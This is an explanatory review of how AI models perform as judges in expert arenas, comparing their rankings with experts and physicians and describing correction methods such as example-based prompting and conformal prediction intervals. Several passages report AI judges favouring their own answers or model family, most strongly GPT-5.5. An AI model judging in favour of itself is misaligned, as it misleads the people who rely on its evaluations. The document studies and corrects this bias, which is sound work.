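Most of this disagreement comes from the human drafts, which the experts ranked first of ten entries and the judge ranked eighth. The published ratings give a correlation of 0.64 for all ten entries, higher than the reported 0.47, perhaps because the reported figure uses expert ratings from only the 500 sampled battles. Without the human drafts, the correlation is 0.97, so Qwen3-235B ordered the AI systems almost exactly as the experts did. It did move both Qwen systems up one place, which may reflect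 a preference for its own model family.

A second AI judge would not have exposed the problem, because Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed with each other on 74–78% of battles for all five ballot questions. The experts agreed with each other on only 56% of battles when judging how well a draft supported its claims. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI judges all tend to prefer fluent, polished text. Agreement between AI judges can therefore reflect shared bias as well as good judgment.

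### AI judges and physicians

In Real-POCQi, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs of answers as the physicians. Feng and colleagues found that the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was the best system, but often ranked the other three systems differently.

Four systems form six pairs, so a ranking can be scored by how many pairs it puts in the physicians' order. The table converts the published rank correlations (Kendall's tau) into this score, averaged over the five dimensions:

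| Judge | Rank correlation with physicians | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.467 | 4.4 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.267 | 3.8 of 6 |
| All three combined | −0.067 | 2.8 of 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.200 | 2.4 of 6 |

Guessing would get three pairs right on average. A judge that put OpenEvidence first would get at least three right, even if it reversed the order of the other three systems, so GPT-5.5's average of 2.4 means that it didn't put OpenEvidence first on every dimension. It strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical usefulness, while the physicians ranked those answers last. Combining the three judges didn't remove the problem.

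Some of the disagreement is harmless. The physicians rated Gemini and Claude almost equally on accuracy, so a judge that reverses those two hasn't made a clear mistake. But GPT-5.5's rank matters, because the physicians placed it well behind the others.

The AI judges also produced larger winning margins than the physicians, which Feng and colleagues describe as overconfidence. This may be partly because the team told the judges to use the full scale and to call a tie only when they couldn't tell the answers apart. The team also used the minimal thinking setting, so the same models might judge better with more time to reason.

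### Correcting a judge with expert votes

One way to remove an AI judge's bias is to collect expert votes on some of the battles, measure how the judge's votes differ, and adjust the rest. Kargi and Salinas mention earlier work that does this. The method saves more expert votes when the judge agrees more closely with the experts, but even with unlimited AI votes, the share saved is at most the square of the correlation between the two sets of votes.

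For a judge that agrees with experts on 65.1% of evenly balanced votes, the correlation is 2 × 0.651 − 1, or 0.30, which reduces the number of expert votes needed by about 9%. The study that needed 780 expert votes would need about 710. A judge as good as SciArena's second expert, with 82% agreement, would reduce the number to about 460.

Better judges would therefore save more expert work. For LitReview Arena, Zhao and colleagues built LitJudge, which shows the AI judge examples of expert votes before it decides. It selects up to three earlier battles with a similar structure, up to three on a similar topic, and up to three research gaps from human drafts. The table gives each judge's rank correlation with the experts on overall usefulness:

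| AI judge | Without examples | With LitJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The paper's abstract reports a correlation of 0.78 for Qwen3-235B with LitJudge. Randomly chosen examples raised the model's correlation only to 0.63, so the selection of examples seems to matter. The stronger models did about as well without examples as Qwen3-235B did with them, which means the widely quoted 0.47 applies to one judge, not to AI judges in general.

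Much of LitJudge's success may come from learning that human drafts usually win. The research gaps it gives the judge all come from human drafts, and the example votes often favour those drafts. Learning only to prefer human drafts would correct the judge's largest error and improve this ranking, but it wouldn't help the judge compare two new AI systems. The team could check this explanation by reporting the correlation without the human drafts.

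The examples and the test battles also came from the same set of 500. Zhao and colleagues report that LitJudge worked well on held-out AI subfields and raised the correlation from 0.59 to 0.88 in a small biology pilot. Both tests still used the same kind of task, with human drafts as competitors.

### Ratings that include the judge's uncertainty

Even an AI judge that ranks models correctly can exaggerate the gaps between them. In LitReview Arena, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were about 1,050 points apart when experts judged them and 2,325 when Qwen3-235B did. Kargi and Salinas found the same pattern on Chatbot Arena, where the judges rated strong models too high and weak ones too low, with an average error of 45.9 points.

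They attribute this to treating every AI vote as certain. Their judges scored both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, including factual accuracy and clarity, and did so twice with the answers in opposite positions. The usual method counts an average score of 9 against 8 as a full win, just like 8 against 2. Kargi and Salinas instead convert the difference in scores, s, into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βs))

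They fit β to human votes on battles that don't include the model being rated. With β at 0.5, a 1-point difference gives the higher-scoring model a 62% chance of winning, and a 6-point difference gives it a 95% chance. The Bradley–Terry model then uses these probabilities instead of wins and losses. The average error fell to 17.9 points, and the order of the models hardly changed.

The size of the score difference may contribute less than this suggests. Counting every win as a 75% chance gave an average error of 17.5 points in a similar test. Kargi and Salinas chose 75% with hindsight, which isn't possible when rating a new model, but the result suggests that most of the gain comes from making the judge less certain.

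#### An interval for the human rating

The second part of the method estimates how far an AI-derived rating may be from the rating that human voters would give. It starts with models that have both:

1. For each model, divide the gap between its two ratings by the statistical uncertainty of the AI-derived one.
2. Sort the results and find the value that covers the chosen share of models. For a 90% interval based on 27 models, this is the 26th smallest.
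3. Multiply that value by the uncertainty of the new model's AI-derived rating to get the margin on each side.

This technique, called *conformal prediction*, accounts for both the judge's past errors and random variation in which battles it judged. Its intervals contain the human rating at least 90% of the time on average, if the new model resembles the earlier ones.

In tests on held-out models, the intervals contained the human rating 92–96% of the time. With the best judge, the typical 90% interval was about ±37 points. Getting the same precision from people would take about 240 votes on the new model, nearly as many as the average MedArena model received in eight months. The AI judge can rate the new model without any human votes on it, but only if people have already rated dozens of other models.

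Kargi and Salinas also tested the method on models that first appeared after three cutoff dates in May 2025, using only earlier models to set the intervals. Coverage was 93%, but the typical interval widened to about ±65 points.

The intervals were less reliable when the voters and questions changed. Intervals set on one Chatbot Arena dataset covered only 71% of the human ratings in a newer one, and 82% on the French arena Compar:IA. Using human ratings from the new setting raised coverage to about 94% in both cases. On the French data, the score differences from two Qwen judges barely predicted the human votes. One of them, Qwen3-32B, changed its preferred answer in 47% of comparisons when the two answers swapped places.

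All of these tests used votes from the public, so nobody yet knows how well the method predicts expert ratings. An expert arena would have to use its own votes to set the intervals. MedArena has only ten ranked models, so a 90% interval would depend only on the judge's largest error, and a 95% interval would need at least 19 models. MedArena's ratings are also uncertain by about 40 points. SciArena is a better place to start because it has 38 ranked models and public votes.
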